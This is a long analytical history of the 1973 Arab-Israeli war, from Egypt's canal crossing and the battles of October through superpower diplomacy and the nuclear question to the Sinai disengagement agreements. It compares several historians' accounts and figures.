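Only 460 Israeli reservists, most with little or no combat experience, held the sixteen occupied forts of the Bar-Lev Line. The nearest armoured brigade should have been in firing positions on the rampart. But Gonen, who commanded the southern front, had ordered the tanks to be there at four o'clock, two hours before he expected the attack. By the time they drove forward, Egyptian infantry was waiting for them.

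The pumps worked, but not everywhere. Many gaps opened within two or three hours, but some filled with mud a metre deep. In the south the hoses cut slowly through clay, and the Third Army needed more than sixteen hours to finish its bridges and ferries. The Second Army, in the north, took nine hours. Gawrych writes that the first tanks crossed ten hours after the attack began. According to the CIA study, which relies largely on Shazly's account, armour was crossing in strength by early evening, which is hard to reconcile with nine hours of bridge-building.

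By dawn on 7 October Egypt had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks on the east bank. Gawrych puts its losses at 280 dead, fifteen aircraft and twenty tanks. The number of dead must have come from the Egyptian side, since only Egypt could have counted them. The army had forecast 17,000 casualties, which would have included the wounded. Even with four wounded for every man killed, 280 deaths would mean only 1,400 casualties, less than a tenth of the forecast.

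Israeli losses are harder to pin down, and the figures for aircraft cover both fronts.

| Israeli losses | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the Sinai | From 291 to about 100 by late morning on 7 October | Israeli divisional commander's report, in Gawrych |
| Tanks in the Sinai | About half of 293 out of action within 36 hours | CIA study |
| Aircraft | 30 in the first 27 hours, 44 in the first 54 | Israeli air force reports, in Gawrych |
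| Aircraft | 10 to 30 per cent of operational aircraft in the first 24 hours | Doran |

The two tank counts may differ partly because crews could repair many of the tanks. Doran's range for aircraft losses looks too high. Thirty losses would be about 7 per cent of Israel's 432 combat aircraft. Thirty per cent would be about 130 aircraft, more than the 102 losses Doran gives for the entire war.

The CIA study found that the missile umbrella helped Egypt mainly by disrupting Israeli air attacks rather than by shooting down aircraft, and that Israel's loss rate was lower than in 1967, when Arab air defences were rudimentary. Pilots released their bombs from a safer distance and often missed. They hit some bridges, but the Egyptians replaced the damaged sections, in some cases within an hour. "We destroyed seven of their bridges, and everyone was happy," Elazar said. "The next day the bridges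 were functional again." Several of those seven bridges were dummies.

Israel's loyalty to the men in the forts added to its losses. Elazar did not want to evacuate them on the first night, and by the time Gonen gave the order, about twenty hours into the war, the Egyptians had surrounded the forts. Tank crews who heard the men's calls for help kept driving towards the canal and into the ambushes.

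### The counterattack of 8 October

On the evening of 7 October, Elazar flew to the Sinai and approved a cautious plan. One reserve division, under Avraham Adan, would attack from north to south along the Egyptian bridgeheads, keeping at least three kilometres from the canal to avoid the worst of the antitank fire. Another, under the future prime minister Ariel Sharon, would stand by. Nobody was to approach the forts or cross the canal without Elazar's permission.

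Gonen changed the plan shortly after midnight. He wanted Adan to reach the forts and prepare to cross to the west bank, apparently because he had concluded from optimistic reports that the Egyptians were about to collapse. Adan had 183 tanks, four self-propelled guns and very little infantry. The air support he expected did not arrive, because most of the aircraft were over the Golan. His leading brigade then drove too far east and missed the bridgeheads, so it had to turn and attack them head-on.

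At 11 a.m. a single Israeli battalion of about 25 tanks charged towards the Firdan bridge, north of Ismailia. It got within 800 metres of the canal before Egyptian missiles, tanks and artillery destroyed 18 of its tanks in a few minutes. At 1.30 p.m. a second battalion of the same size attacked. The Egyptian divisional commander, whose intelligence had warned him, let it drive into a gap between two of his brigades. It also lost 18 tanks, and the Egyptians captured its commander, Asaf Yaguri, and showed him on television that evening. Sharon's division had spent the critical hours driving south on Gonen's orders and then back again.

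By nightfall Adan had about a hundred working tanks. The Egyptians had pushed outwards that afternoon. One division captured a group of hills overlooking an important road junction, though others fell several kilometres short of their targets. Gonen said this was "not the Egyptian Army of 1967."

Writers have often cited the defeat as proof of what the Sagger could do. Doran says that Saggers destroyed most of the roughly 1,000 tanks Israel lost in the war, but the CIA study concludes that enemy tanks hit at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed. The study's information was, by its own account, flawed and incomplete, but CIA analysts had counted wrecks, and Doran gives no breakdown. The CIA figure also covers the whole war, including large tank battles later in the month, so missiles may well have accounted for a greater share in the first three days. On 8 October a combination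 of weapons did the damage, and Gonen had sent the tanks against it one battalion at a time.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

Doran argues that the force of Egypt's attack surprised Israel as much as its timing, because nobody had foreseen how Egypt would combine weapons that Israel already knew about. He therefore disagrees with the many Israelis who have assumed that two more days' notice would have made the 1973 war go like the one in 1967. An orderly call-up would not have helped pilots get past the missiles. The tank crews who charged on 8 October were reservists who had already mobilised, and they attacked as they had learned to in 1967.

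Doran is most convincing about the missiles. A warning would have helped against them mainly if Israel had used the time to bomb them first. Meir refused a preemptive strike on 6 October and would hardly have allowed one earlier. Doran traces her refusal to August 1970, when Nixon stressed that Israel must never be the one to break the ceasefire.

His argument is weaker for the crossing itself. For several hours the Egyptians on the east bank had no tanks with them, and their engineers stood in the open, washing away a sand wall with hoses. Israel's forward brigade had 110 tanks. If those tanks had been on the rampart at two o'clock, they would have taken heavy fire from the Egyptian mounds, but they would also have been firing down on men in rubber boats. If reserves had already been on the Golan, they could have freed aircraft for the Sinai. Aircraft not needed to rescue the ground troops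 could have attacked the missile sites once the war began, as the air force had planned.

The charge on 8 October could also have been avoided. In Gawrych's account, Gonen had discarded the careful plan overnight, though Doran says the tank commanders were following carefully laid plans. Adan had wanted to wait for more infantry and artillery, and with an earlier call-up he might have had them. Adan later wrote that "we were prisoners of our own doctrine", which partly supports Doran, since a warning would not have changed what Israeli officers believed about Egyptian soldiers.

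### The limits of the method

Egypt's methods worked only while its army stayed within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles and let the Israelis attack. A soldier firing a Sagger anti-tank missile needed cover and a target coming towards him. If the Egyptians advanced across open ground, they would lose that advantage and face Israeli crews who were better at fighting on the move. The CIA study described the Arab armies as "tough on defense but ill trained and poorly led on offense".

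The planned operations beyond the bridgeheads had already shown the danger of advancing that far. On 6 October a marine brigade of 1,000 men crossed the Bitter Lakes, along the canal, in half an hour without a casualty. One of its two battalions then headed for the Mitla Pass, where its light tanks met heavier Israeli ones, and it retreated with severe losses. Helicopters also carried commandos deep into the Sinai to delay the Israeli reserves. One company held up an armoured brigade near Romani and killed about thirty Israelis, but lost 75 of its own men. An Israeli source estimates that Egypt sent 1,700 commandos and lost 1,100 of them killed, wounded or captured, along with twenty helicopters. Egyptian accounts rate the raids much more highly, and Gawrych thinks the raids caused real delay and anxiety behind the Israeli lines.

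The Israelis learned quickly. Tank crews began posting one tank to watch for missile launches and warn the others. They found that firing at the launch point could make the operator lose control of his missile. The Israelis also went back to sending infantry and tanks forward together. Early on 9 October Elazar suspended offensive operations in the Sinai. Sharon attacked that day anyway and lost about fifty tanks, but after that the charges largely stopped. The Egyptians could still hold their strip of the east bank, but they could no longer count on the Israelis to drive into their ambushes.

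## How the war outgrew its limits

Sadat could not keep the war limited on his own, and Israel had no reason to respect the limits he had chosen. Its commanders intended to cross the canal in turn and destroy the Egyptian army. Sadat expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stop the fighting before that happened. He opened a secret wartime channel to Kissinger to draw the Americans in, and he had Soviet Scud missiles to discourage Israel from bombing Egyptian cities in the meantime.

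### The message to Kissinger

On 7 October, the second day of the war, Hafez Ismail sent Kissinger a message through the CIA's station in Cairo. He asked for a return to the 1967 borders but wrote that Egypt did not seek to "widen the confrontation". According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a commentary on declassified American documents, Kissinger found the territorial terms unacceptable but the message extraordinarily significant. Egypt was fighting American-supplied forces, yet it was treating Washington as the key to a settlement. Kissinger later wrote that he had not taken Sadat seriously until then. On 8 October he offered to help stop the fighting and to work personally on a settlement, though he expected Israel to be winning soon.

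The message disclosed that Egypt did not plan to go much further. Heikal, who fell out with Sadat after the war, condemned him for revealing this so early to the United States, Israel's main ally. If the Americans passed it on, Israel could turn its forces against Syria without worrying about the Sinai.

Heikal had a point, but it is hard to show that the message did any harm. Gawrych attributes Israel's decision to deal with Syria first to its shortage of tanks, and the Israeli air force was giving priority to the Golan from the start. Sadat also ran a risk with his ally, because Assad believed Egypt was heading for the passes. By 10 October a source inside the Egyptian government was describing similarly modest aims to American diplomats in Cairo, and some of this reached the Associated Press.

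Historians have to judge these exchanges largely from the American side. Quandt (2023), who was acting head of the Middle East office on Nixon's National Security Council during the war, notes that the Arab documentation is much less complete than the American and Israeli records.

### The Scuds

The Scud was a ballistic missile that could hit Tel Aviv from the eastern Nile Delta. Egypt received its first Scuds in late August 1973, but Israeli intelligence doubted that Egyptian crews could operate them before 1974. On 16 October Sadat publicly threatened to fire missiles in response to attacks deep inside Egypt, and Dayan dropped the idea of bombing economic targets there.

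During the war Israel bombed power stations, fuel stores and bridges across Syria, but it largely spared similar targets in Egypt, which it had bombed freely in 1970. This suggests that Egypt's Scuds did deter Israel. The comparison is imperfect, because Syria had already fired rockets into northern Israel, and Israeli pilots had more urgent work along the canal.

Crews in Egypt fired three Scuds in the last minutes before the ceasefire of 22 October, one towards Arish in the northern Sinai and two at Israeli troops by the canal. The missiles killed seven soldiers. Sadat said he had ordered the launch to show Israel that he had such weapons. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat, wrote that Soviet crews fired them with permission from their own defence minister and without telling the Egyptians. If Israelyan is right, Sadat did not fully control the weapon he was using to keep the war limited.

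### The pause and Syria's collapse

Egypt's army at first stopped where Sadat wanted it to. On 8 October, the day Israel's counterattack failed, he ordered Ahmad Ismail to pause. In the early hours of 9 October, Heikal asked Sadat about the passes. Sadat replied that he did not want to push too fast just to occupy more territory, and added, "We must make the enemy bleed." Both field army commanders wanted time to reorganise, because some of their infantry divisions had not reached their objectives. Israeli aircraft had also wrecked the equivalent of three of Egypt's twelve heavy bridges, which raised concern about supplies in the weeks ahead. But a group of senior officers urged Ahmad Ismail to advance at once, because they feared that a pause would give Israel the initiative.

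They were right about the initiative. Elazar had only 400 tanks left in the Sinai, and he used the lull there to concentrate on Syria. By 10 October his troops had pushed the Syrians off the Golan Heights, and the Israeli cabinet approved an advance to within artillery range of Damascus, which began at 11 a.m. on 11 October. An Egyptian drive to the passes on 9 October might have prevented this, and it would have met a weaker enemy than the one Egypt attacked five days later. But the Egyptian tanks would still have had to fight beyond the range of their own missiles.

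Assad had been willing to stop fighting while he still held most of the Golan, but Sadat wanted a stronger position in the Sinai first. When the Soviet ambassador asked about more help for Syria, Sadat said the Syrians could go on the defensive and wage guerrilla warfare. On 11 October an emissary from Assad came to Cairo to appeal for an Egyptian attack towards the Sinai passes. This time Sadat agreed. Gawrych thinks he had little choice, since abandoning Syria would have ruined his standing among the Arab states, and Egypt depended on money from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

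### A ceasefire that Sadat refused

Sadat could probably have had a ceasefire before his tanks moved. Soviet leaders expected the Arabs to lose and had pressed for one since the first days of the war. On 10 October they told Kissinger they were interested in a Security Council resolution for a ceasefire in place, provided another country introduced it. This would have left Egypt holding the whole strip it had taken on the east bank, with no Israeli troops on the other side of the canal. Kissinger stalled to give Israel time to advance. By the time Israel was ready to accept, its gains in Syria had turned Sadat against the idea.

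The refusal is puzzling. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reports Kissinger saying on 13 October that Sadat himself had proposed going through the Security Council that Wednesday. Sadat probably wanted a resolution that also committed Israel to withdraw. A ceasefire alone would have left him with his bridgeheads and no promise of anything more.

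Soviet leaders called Sadat's refusal to stop the war a "gross political and strategic blunder", and they had a strong case. He had gone to war for a small success that would bring in the superpowers, and on 13 October he had that success and the superpowers were offering to stop the war. The Washington Institute also places Egypt's biggest miscalculation during the war rather than before it.

Both superpowers were by now flying weapons to their allies. The Soviet airlift encouraged Egypt and Syria to go on fighting, and on 13 October Nixon ordered a large airlift to Israel. Kissinger later told his staff that, having failed to get Egypt's agreement, he wanted the Arabs to reach the point where they "would have to ask for a cease-fire rather than we". Sadat had assumed that fear of a confrontation would make the superpowers end the war quickly, but for about a week they helped prolong it.

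### The attack of 14 October

Early on 12 October, Sadat ordered an advance towards the passes for the next morning. Shazly and the commanders of both field armies objected that it was too late to leave the cover of their air defences. Ahmad Ismail had opposed such an advance three days earlier, but he obeyed the order and won his commanders only a day's delay.

Sadat and Ahmad Ismail tried to limit the risk by leaving the five infantry divisions in their bridgeheads and attacking with the armoured reserves, which meant bringing more tanks over from the west bank. At 6.30 a.m. on 14 October four armoured brigades and one mechanised brigade attacked along four routes, across open ground and with the sun in their eyes. The Israelis were waiting in defensive positions, some of them with TOW antitank missiles newly arrived from the United States. Egyptian tanks were now charging missile teams,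 as Israeli tanks had done six days earlier. By early afternoon the Egyptians were in full retreat.

Gawrych puts Egypt's losses at about 250 tanks in one day, more than the 240 it had lost in the whole war until then. Burr cites an Israeli claim of 280 and an Egyptian claim of 76. The Egyptian figure must be too low if Gawrych's brigade totals are even roughly accurate, because two brigades alone lost 118 tanks. One, sent towards the Mitla Pass, lost 60 of its 124 tanks in less than eight hours. The other, which had not fought before that day, also began with 124 and finished with 66.

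Elazar telephoned Meir that night. "We are back to ourselves and they [the Egyptians] are back to themselves," he told her.

### Israel crosses the canal

Israel would probably have tried to cross the canal even if Egypt had stayed in its bridgeheads. Adan wrote that virtually no Israeli doubted the war would be decided on the west bank. But Egypt's attack made the crossing much easier because it used up tanks that should have opposed the crossing. The 21st Armoured Division had been part of the reserve on the west bank, but by the evening of 14 October all of it was in the Sinai, with 136 tanks left of its pre-war 280.

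The Israeli cabinet approved the crossing half an hour after midnight. Sharon's division was to seize both banks of the canal at Deversoir, at the northern end of the Great Bitter Lake. Adan's division would then pass through, destroy missile sites and race south to Suez City to cut off Egypt's Third Army on the east bank. Each side had about 700 tanks left, but Israel could concentrate its tanks at one point. Israeli planners allowed two days for the operation.

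It took more than a week, mainly because the Egyptian infantry fought so well around the Chinese Farm, the Israelis' name for an agricultural station on the east bank. The Israeli brigade clearing the way to the canal started the evening of 15 October with 97 tanks and had 41 left by four the next morning. Sharon said the Israelis lost 300 dead that night.

Paratroopers began crossing at 1.35 a.m. on 16 October, followed by thirty tanks on rafts. But the Egyptians still blocked the roads behind them, and no more tanks could cross for 37 hours. Dayan recommended abandoning the operation.

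Egypt's generals wasted these hours. The Second Army's headquarters learned almost immediately that Israelis were on the west bank of the canal, but it underestimated the force and sent small units against it one after another. General Command in Cairo then repeated the mistake. Adan's division crossed on the night of 17 October, and the next day the exhausted Egyptian brigade holding the roads withdrew.

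The Israeli tanks on the west bank of the canal attacked the anti-aircraft missile sites, which had little defence against them because most of the Egyptian armour that should have protected the sites had gone east. As the gap in the air defences widened, Egypt sent up the fighters it had been saving, and the Israelis beat them. Even with control of the air, Adan needed five days of nearly continuous fighting to surround Suez City, advancing about 20 kilometres a day.

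### Shazly's advice

On 18 October Ahmad Ismail sent Shazly to the front to defeat the Israeli crossing. Shazly came back on the evening of the 20th and called the situation critical. He wanted to bring four armoured brigades back to the west bank within 24 hours, before the Israelis could encircle the troops on the east bank. Ahmad Ismail refused, and Shazly asked for Sadat to come to the command centre and decide.

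Sadat arrived at 10.30 p.m., spoke privately with Ahmad Ismail for almost an hour and then heard his other commanders. Shazly, who had demanded the meeting, did not speak. Sadat said, "We will not withdraw a single soldier to the west," and left.

On purely military grounds, Shazly's judgement was better. The encirclement he feared took place within days, and he wanted to withdraw only tanks from the east bank, not the whole army. But Sadat had gone to war for that strip of land, and both superpowers were already working on a ceasefire that would freeze the armies where they stood. Sadat and Ahmad Ismail also remembered how a withdrawal in 1967 had turned into a rout, and taking armour away from tired infantry might have started another.

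Sadat came out of the meeting worried, and shortly after two in the morning he told his advisers that the army and the country were in grave danger and that he would accept a ceasefire in place. He had refused much the same terms a week before, when his position was far stronger.

### The ceasefire of 22 October and the Third Army

Kissinger was already in Moscow at Brezhnev's invitation. Before leaving, he had told Hafez Ismail in *Backchannel Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the Egyptian Presidential Adviser* that he wanted to stay in touch through their special channel. Arab oil producers had cut their output, and on 20 October Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to the United States in response to Nixon's request for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel. That gave Washington another reason to end the war, although Kissinger was still trying to buy time for the Israeli army.

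Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on a text on 21 October, and the Security Council adopted it as Resolution 338. It called for a ceasefire in place from the evening of 22 October and for negotiations between the parties. This offered Sadat what he had wanted, an end to the fighting that led to talks. But the resolution did not provide for anyone to supervise the ceasefire.

When the ceasefire began, Israeli guns could hit the road from Cairo to Suez City, but Israeli troops had not yet surrounded the Third Army. Kissinger had given the Israelis reason to think they could keep fighting. He sent word from Moscow that he would understand if Israel needed "some additional time" for its military dispositions. In Tel Aviv on 22 October he told Meir that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved during the night, while he was flying home. Elazar told him the same day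 that Israel could finish the Third Army in two or three days.

Each side accused the other of firing first. Adan later wrote that he had decided to "finish off the job", and on the morning of 23 October Meir approved a new offensive. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, told Kissinger that Israel was breaking the ceasefire to isolate the Third Army. By the time the attack reached the coast south of Suez City, it had trapped 30,000 to 40,000 Egyptian soldiers with 300 tanks. Adan also tried to take the city, but soldiers, militia and townspeople fought him off, killing 80 of his men and wounding 120. Kissinger admitted afterwards that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

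### The Soviet threat and the American alert

Sadat now asked Nixon to intervene, by force if necessary, and on 24 October he called publicly for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire. Nixon answered through the secret channel that the United States would veto such a force, because it might bring the two powers into conflict in Egypt.

At about 10 p.m. in Washington, the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev proposed that the two governments send troops together. If the Americans would not, Brezhnev wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The Soviets had put seven airborne divisions on alert.

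Kissinger and a small group of officials met into the early hours without Nixon, who was absorbed in Watergate and did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day. At 11.41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide to Defence Condition 3, a raised level of readiness that covered nuclear units. It was the first global alert since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The group also warned Brezhnev, in Nixon's name, that acting alone would have "incalculable consequences".

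Burr thinks both governments overreacted. Israelyan, who took part in the Soviet discussions, says Brezhnev added the threat himself to make the Americans restrain Israel, and that nobody in the Politburo meant to send troops. Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat on 25 October that the threat was a bluff, but years later he said he had not seen it as one. Quandt, who was working on the crisis, thought it was a bluff and that the Soviets deserved a lesson for it. The danger was still real, because officials on each side were guessing at the other's intentions while Israel and Egypt went on fighting.

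The Americans also pressed Cairo. According to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, another message from Nixon went to Sadat at 11.55 p.m., which Kissinger said was meant to get Egypt to withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops. Egypt gave way with open reluctance. In *Backchannel Message From the Egyptian Presidential Adviser for National Security Affairs*, Hafez Ismail replied that his government had wanted a joint American and Soviet presence and was turning to the Security Council because Washington refused. Keesing's Record of World Events' *Security Council Resolution for Despatch of U.N. Peace-keeping Force to Middle East* (1973) credits the Council's vote of 25 October with ending the threat of a confrontation. The vote created a United Nations force that excluded troops from the Council's permanent members, and therefore Soviet and American soldiers.

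The Third Army remained trapped after Israeli ground and air forces drove back its attempt to break out on 26 October. Sadat threatened to reopen its supply lines himself, and senior Pentagon officials seriously proposed that the United States supply it. Under American pressure, Israel let food and other non-military supplies through. Israeli and Egyptian officers began talks on 28 October, but the encirclement lasted until February 1974.

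### What each side held

When the fighting ended, Egypt held two strips of the east bank, the Second Army's in the north and the Third Army's in the south, with an Israeli corridor between them. Together the strips are usually estimated at 1,000 to 1,200 square kilometres, about 2 per cent of the Sinai.

Israel held roughly 1,600 square kilometres west of the canal, from the edge of Ismailia to the Gulf of Suez. It had captured neither Ismailia nor Suez City, but its forward troops were about 100 kilometres from Cairo. On the Syrian front it had retaken all of the Golan and advanced 20 kilometres further, to within 40 kilometres of Damascus.

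Israel had therefore taken more new ground than it lost. But its position west of the canal depended on a narrow corridor through Egyptian lines, and Israel had to keep reservists in uniform for months to hold it. The number of dead is uncertain. Gawrych counts more than 2,800 Israeli dead, while Burr gives 2,200 and puts the Arab dead at 8,500.

### The nuclear question

Most governments assumed in 1973 that Israel had nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. The best-known account of their role in the war is by the American journalist Seymour Hersh, who wrote in 1991 that Israel armed its nuclear missiles early in the war to blackmail Washington into sending weapons. Burr gives a cautious version, in which Meir rejected military advice to use nuclear weapons but ordered Jericho missiles put on alert, at least partly to influence the Americans. He suggests that Dinitz may have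 raised the subject with Kissinger on 9 October. The two men talked without a notetaker and no record of what they said exists, so this part of the story is speculation.

Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) examined the alleged alert most thoroughly in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, using American archives and interviews with participants. They conclude that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear weapons or the forces that would deliver them. They judge that these steps were precautionary and not meant as a signal to anyone. American intelligence very probably noticed, and its report reached senior officials but did not significantly affect their decisions. Kissinger had ordinary reasons to send weapons, since Israel had just told him it had lost about 500 tanks, and he did not want a Soviet ally to win.

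Colby and colleagues also think it likely that Dayan went further on about 7 October, when he was at his most pessimistic. He apparently proposed preparing for a "demonstration", a nuclear explosion to frighten the Arabs, and Meir and the other ministers turned him down. The main witness is Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili. His account is credible, but he was not in the room and said that Galili told him about it straight afterwards. Dayan may have ordered minor measures on his own authority, but Colby and colleagues do not have enough evidence to say so firmly.

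The study also mentions a separate incident that it did not investigate. On about 17 October, according to the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, Israel and the United States feared that Egypt's Scuds might carry Soviet nuclear warheads. Elazar reportedly had a missile battery placed in the open, where Soviet satellites would see it. If this is true, it was a deliberate nuclear signal, unlike the measures of the first days.

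Israel's presumed nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt's attack because Israel could not credibly threaten to use them over a strip of desert by the canal. The strip was Egyptian territory, more than 100 kilometres from Israel's 1967 border, and losing it did not endanger Israel's survival. Colby and colleagues find that American officials thought Israel might use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, and did not believe it was close to that point even on 7 October. Sadat could likewise reason that taking the strip would not provoke a nuclear strike.

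The limited range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles was reason enough for Sadat to keep his army near the canal, so Israel's nuclear weapons are not needed to explain why it stopped there. He later sent troops beyond the missiles' cover because Syria was in trouble, and he showed no sign of treating the Sinai passes as a nuclear boundary.

### Small aims or outside rescue?

On one reading, the war's limits largely held because Egypt's aims were small. Israel did not use its most destructive weapons or bomb Egyptian cities as it had in 1970, and the Egyptians kept most of the ground they had taken in the first days. Sadat's restraint also made him someone Washington could deal with. On the first day of the war, before Sadat had sent any message, Kissinger's staff warned that a "major Arab defeat" would endanger American interests and destroy the chance of a settlement. When Sadat then said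 he did not want to widen the war, he gave them another reason to prevent such a defeat.

Egypt's aims were modest, but Israeli commanders responded to the seizure of a ten-kilometre strip by trying to destroy the force that had seized it, and they continued after the ceasefire. Sadat also went beyond his own limits when he ordered an attack on 14 October, in which Egypt lost the reserves it needed to protect its gains.

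The other reading, that outsiders rescued Egypt, explains the last week of the war better. Without American pressure, Israel could have starved the Third Army into surrender. Egypt's soldiers still deserve some credit, because they held Ismailia and Suez City, and the surrounded units did not collapse. If the army had collapsed as it did in 1967, Washington would have had little left to save by 25 October.

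The superpowers had also helped put Egypt in danger. Kissinger delayed the first ceasefire and encouraged Israel to stretch the second, while Soviet weapons made it easier for Sadat to fight on. Sadat was right that the superpowers would not let Egypt be crushed, but he had no influence over when they would act, and he turned down the ceasefire that would have suited him best. When they stepped in, his Third Army depended on American pressure on Israel for food and water.

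## Whether the war brought about the peace

Sadat had fought to get negotiations started, but when they began he needed Israel's permission to send water to his Third Army. Egypt and Israel signed the peace treaty more than five years later, in March 1979. During those years Egypt regained Sinai territory in stages and made concessions at each one.

### The Third Army as a bargaining chip

Efraim Halevy, a former head of the Mossad, recalls in The Washington Institute's *Implications of the October War* that Meir offered to let water through if Egyptian officers would talk directly to Israeli ones. Kissinger told her that Egypt would never agree, but it soon did. On 28 October, at Kilometre 101 on the road from Cairo to Suez, General Gamasy met Aharon Yariv, the former intelligence chief who had once dismissed Sadat as colourless and weak.

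Kissinger met Sadat for the first time on 7 November, in Cairo. Sadat wanted Israel to return to the lines of 22 October, which would have freed the Third Army. Kissinger replied that getting Israel to move back those few kilometres would take as much effort as getting it off the west bank of the Suez Canal. He said the United States would try for the larger withdrawal if Sadat could accept the encirclement for some weeks, and Sadat agreed.

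The Office of the Historian found no official record of the conversation, so historians depend on the two men's memoirs. Kissinger was astonished that Sadat did not haggle. Sadat recalled boasting that he had twice as many tanks as the Israelis west of the canal and could have destroyed them. In *Step by Step in the Middle East*, the journalist Edward Sheehan (1976) reports that Egyptians told him Kissinger had hinted he might let Israel attack the Third Army. Kissinger hardly needed to hint at this, since Sadat already knew that the army's survival depended on him.

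Under the six-point agreement that followed, Suez City and the Third Army received regular non-military supplies, and the two sides exchanged prisoners. Egypt also promised privately to ease its blockade of Israeli shipping at the southern end of the Red Sea.

The generals at Kilometre 101 then began negotiating a wider withdrawal. The historian Kenneth Stein (2013), in *Evolving a Diplomatic Legacy from the October War*, argues that they had worked out nearly all of it by late November, when Kissinger asked Meir to stop the talks. Kissinger wanted to save the agreement for a peace conference in Geneva, where he could take charge of it.

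Stein probably overstates how close the two sides were to an agreement. He reports that Yariv offered to withdraw beyond the Sinai passes if Egypt thinned out its forces. But in the American minutes of a meeting in January 1974, Kissinger describes Yariv's idea as a withdrawal of ten to twelve kilometres. Kissinger had a motive to belittle talks he had stopped, but Gamasy, who was also at the meeting, said "We heard all this from Yariv" when he saw the tiny force that Israel would allow Egypt east of the canal.

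### The agreement of January 1974

Egypt and Israel signed their disengagement agreement on 18 January 1974. Kurt Waldheim, the UN secretary-general, sent the text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General* (1974). Under the agreement, Israel would leave the west bank of the canal and pull back on the east bank to a line just short of the Giddi and Mitla passes. UN troops would stand between the armies. The pullback was Israel's first withdrawal from land it had occupied in 1967, according to Israel State Archives' *The Agreement on Separation of Forces with Egypt, Sinai I* (2014).

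In return, Egypt dismantled most of its bridgehead. Israel had first proposed that Egypt keep two or three battalions and no tanks there. Foreign Minister Ismail Fahmy protested that this was "meant to undo the effects of October 6, not only politically but militarily". The final limit was eight battalions and 30 tanks, according to unconfirmed reports in JTA's *Israel, Egypt Agree on Disengagement*, compared with the 400 tanks Egypt had sent across the canal by the first morning of the war.

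Sadat would not sign a promise to Israel limiting Egyptian troops on Egyptian soil, so he suggested putting the limits in an American letter to both governments. He also refused to let Israeli ships use the canal.

Israel could now send home some of its reservists, about 40,000 in the first stage, as the chief of staff said in JTA's *Demobilization Follows Disengagement Accord*. The United States also told Israel in a memorandum, reproduced in Center for Israel Education's *Separation of Forces Agreement Between Israel and Egypt* (1974), that Egypt intended to reopen the canal and rebuild the cities beside it. Dayan had wanted this since 1971 because he thought Egypt would be less willing to fight next to a working canal. Meir had rejected his plan for a partial withdrawal, arguing that if Israel retreated an inch, it would "in no time land at the international border". Israel withdrew to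 that border eight years after the 1974 agreement.

The war allowed Sadat to keep troops on the east bank of the canal, which Israel had refused to accept in 1971, though he kept far fewer than he had sent across. He dropped his other 1971 demand, that Israel's first withdrawal be linked to a complete one.

### What the oil embargo changed

Before the war, Sadat had proposed using oil as leverage, and in the spring of 1973 King Faisal of Saudi Arabia began warning Washington that he might use it that way. The Arab producers announced that they would keep up the pressure until Israel left all the land it had taken in 1967, including East Jerusalem. They cut world output by about 9 per cent, according to The Cairo Review, and oil prices rose fourfold. By then the United States imported 36 per cent of its oil.

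In November Faisal told Kissinger that the embargo pained him, but that he needed something to show the other Arab governments before he could end it. He wanted a public American statement that Israel must withdraw, but Kissinger refused. At the end of December Nixon wrote to Sadat that he could not "move decisively" until the embargo ended, and after the January agreement Sadat urged the Saudis to lift it. They had their own reasons to agree: other countries were reselling oil to the United States, a deep recession would have hurt the Saudis too, and they relied on American protection. The producers lifted the embargo on 18 March 1974, while Israel still held nearly all the territory it had held before the war.

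On 8 October, more than a week before the oil producers acted, Kissinger offered to work on a settlement. The Cairo Review therefore seems too generous in crediting the embargo with launching American diplomacy after the war. The embargo did make Kissinger hurry, and it probably helped Egypt get the first agreement within three months, but Israel made its two larger withdrawals from the Sinai after the embargo ended.

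### The second Sinai agreement and Israel's change of government

Labor, Meir's party, lost seats in the December 1973 election but stayed in power. In February 1974 reservists coming home from the front began demonstrating against the government, and anger grew in April after the Agranat Commission spared Meir and Dayan blame. Meir resigned that month, and Dayan left office with her government. Yitzhak Rabin, who had been in Washington until the spring of 1973 and bore no blame for the surprise attack, became prime minister.

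Rabin resisted a second withdrawal, and Kissinger's negotiations collapsed in March 1975. Under the agreement he secured that September, Israel left the passes, which became part of a UN buffer zone, and returned the Abu Rudeis oil wells to Egypt. In the *Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement*, published by the Office of the Historian, each side promised not to threaten or use force against the other. Egypt also allowed non-military cargoes to and from Israel through the canal, which it had refused to discuss in January 1974.

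The United States paid for much of this. Washington promised Israel two to three billion dollars a year for five years, F-15 fighters, and access to oil if there was another war, according to the scholar Ofer Israeli. American civilians would run an early-warning post in the Sinai. American economic aid to Egypt also rose from $372 million to $987 million in the 1976 fiscal year, and by February 1976 President Gerald Ford had approved the sale of six C-130 transport aircraft to Cairo, according to Scowcroft's 1976 memorandum, *U.S. Military Relationship with Egypt*.

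In May 1977 Labor lost power for the first time since Israel's founding in 1948. The Cairo Review treats this as a consequence of the war, which had damaged the party's reputation for competence. But inflation and financial scandals also hurt Labor, and a new centrist party took many of its votes. The new prime minister, Menachem Begin, had spent his career arguing that Israel should keep the West Bank.

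### Jerusalem, Camp David and the treaty

Jimmy Carter, who became American president in January 1977, wanted to settle the whole conflict at a new Geneva conference. Sadat feared that this would give Syria a veto over the return of the Sinai. He sent an envoy to Morocco for secret talks with Dayan, now Begin's foreign minister. In October Carter brought the Soviet Union back into the diplomacy, which neither Egypt nor Israel wanted. On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go even to Jerusalem, and ten days later he landed in Israel.

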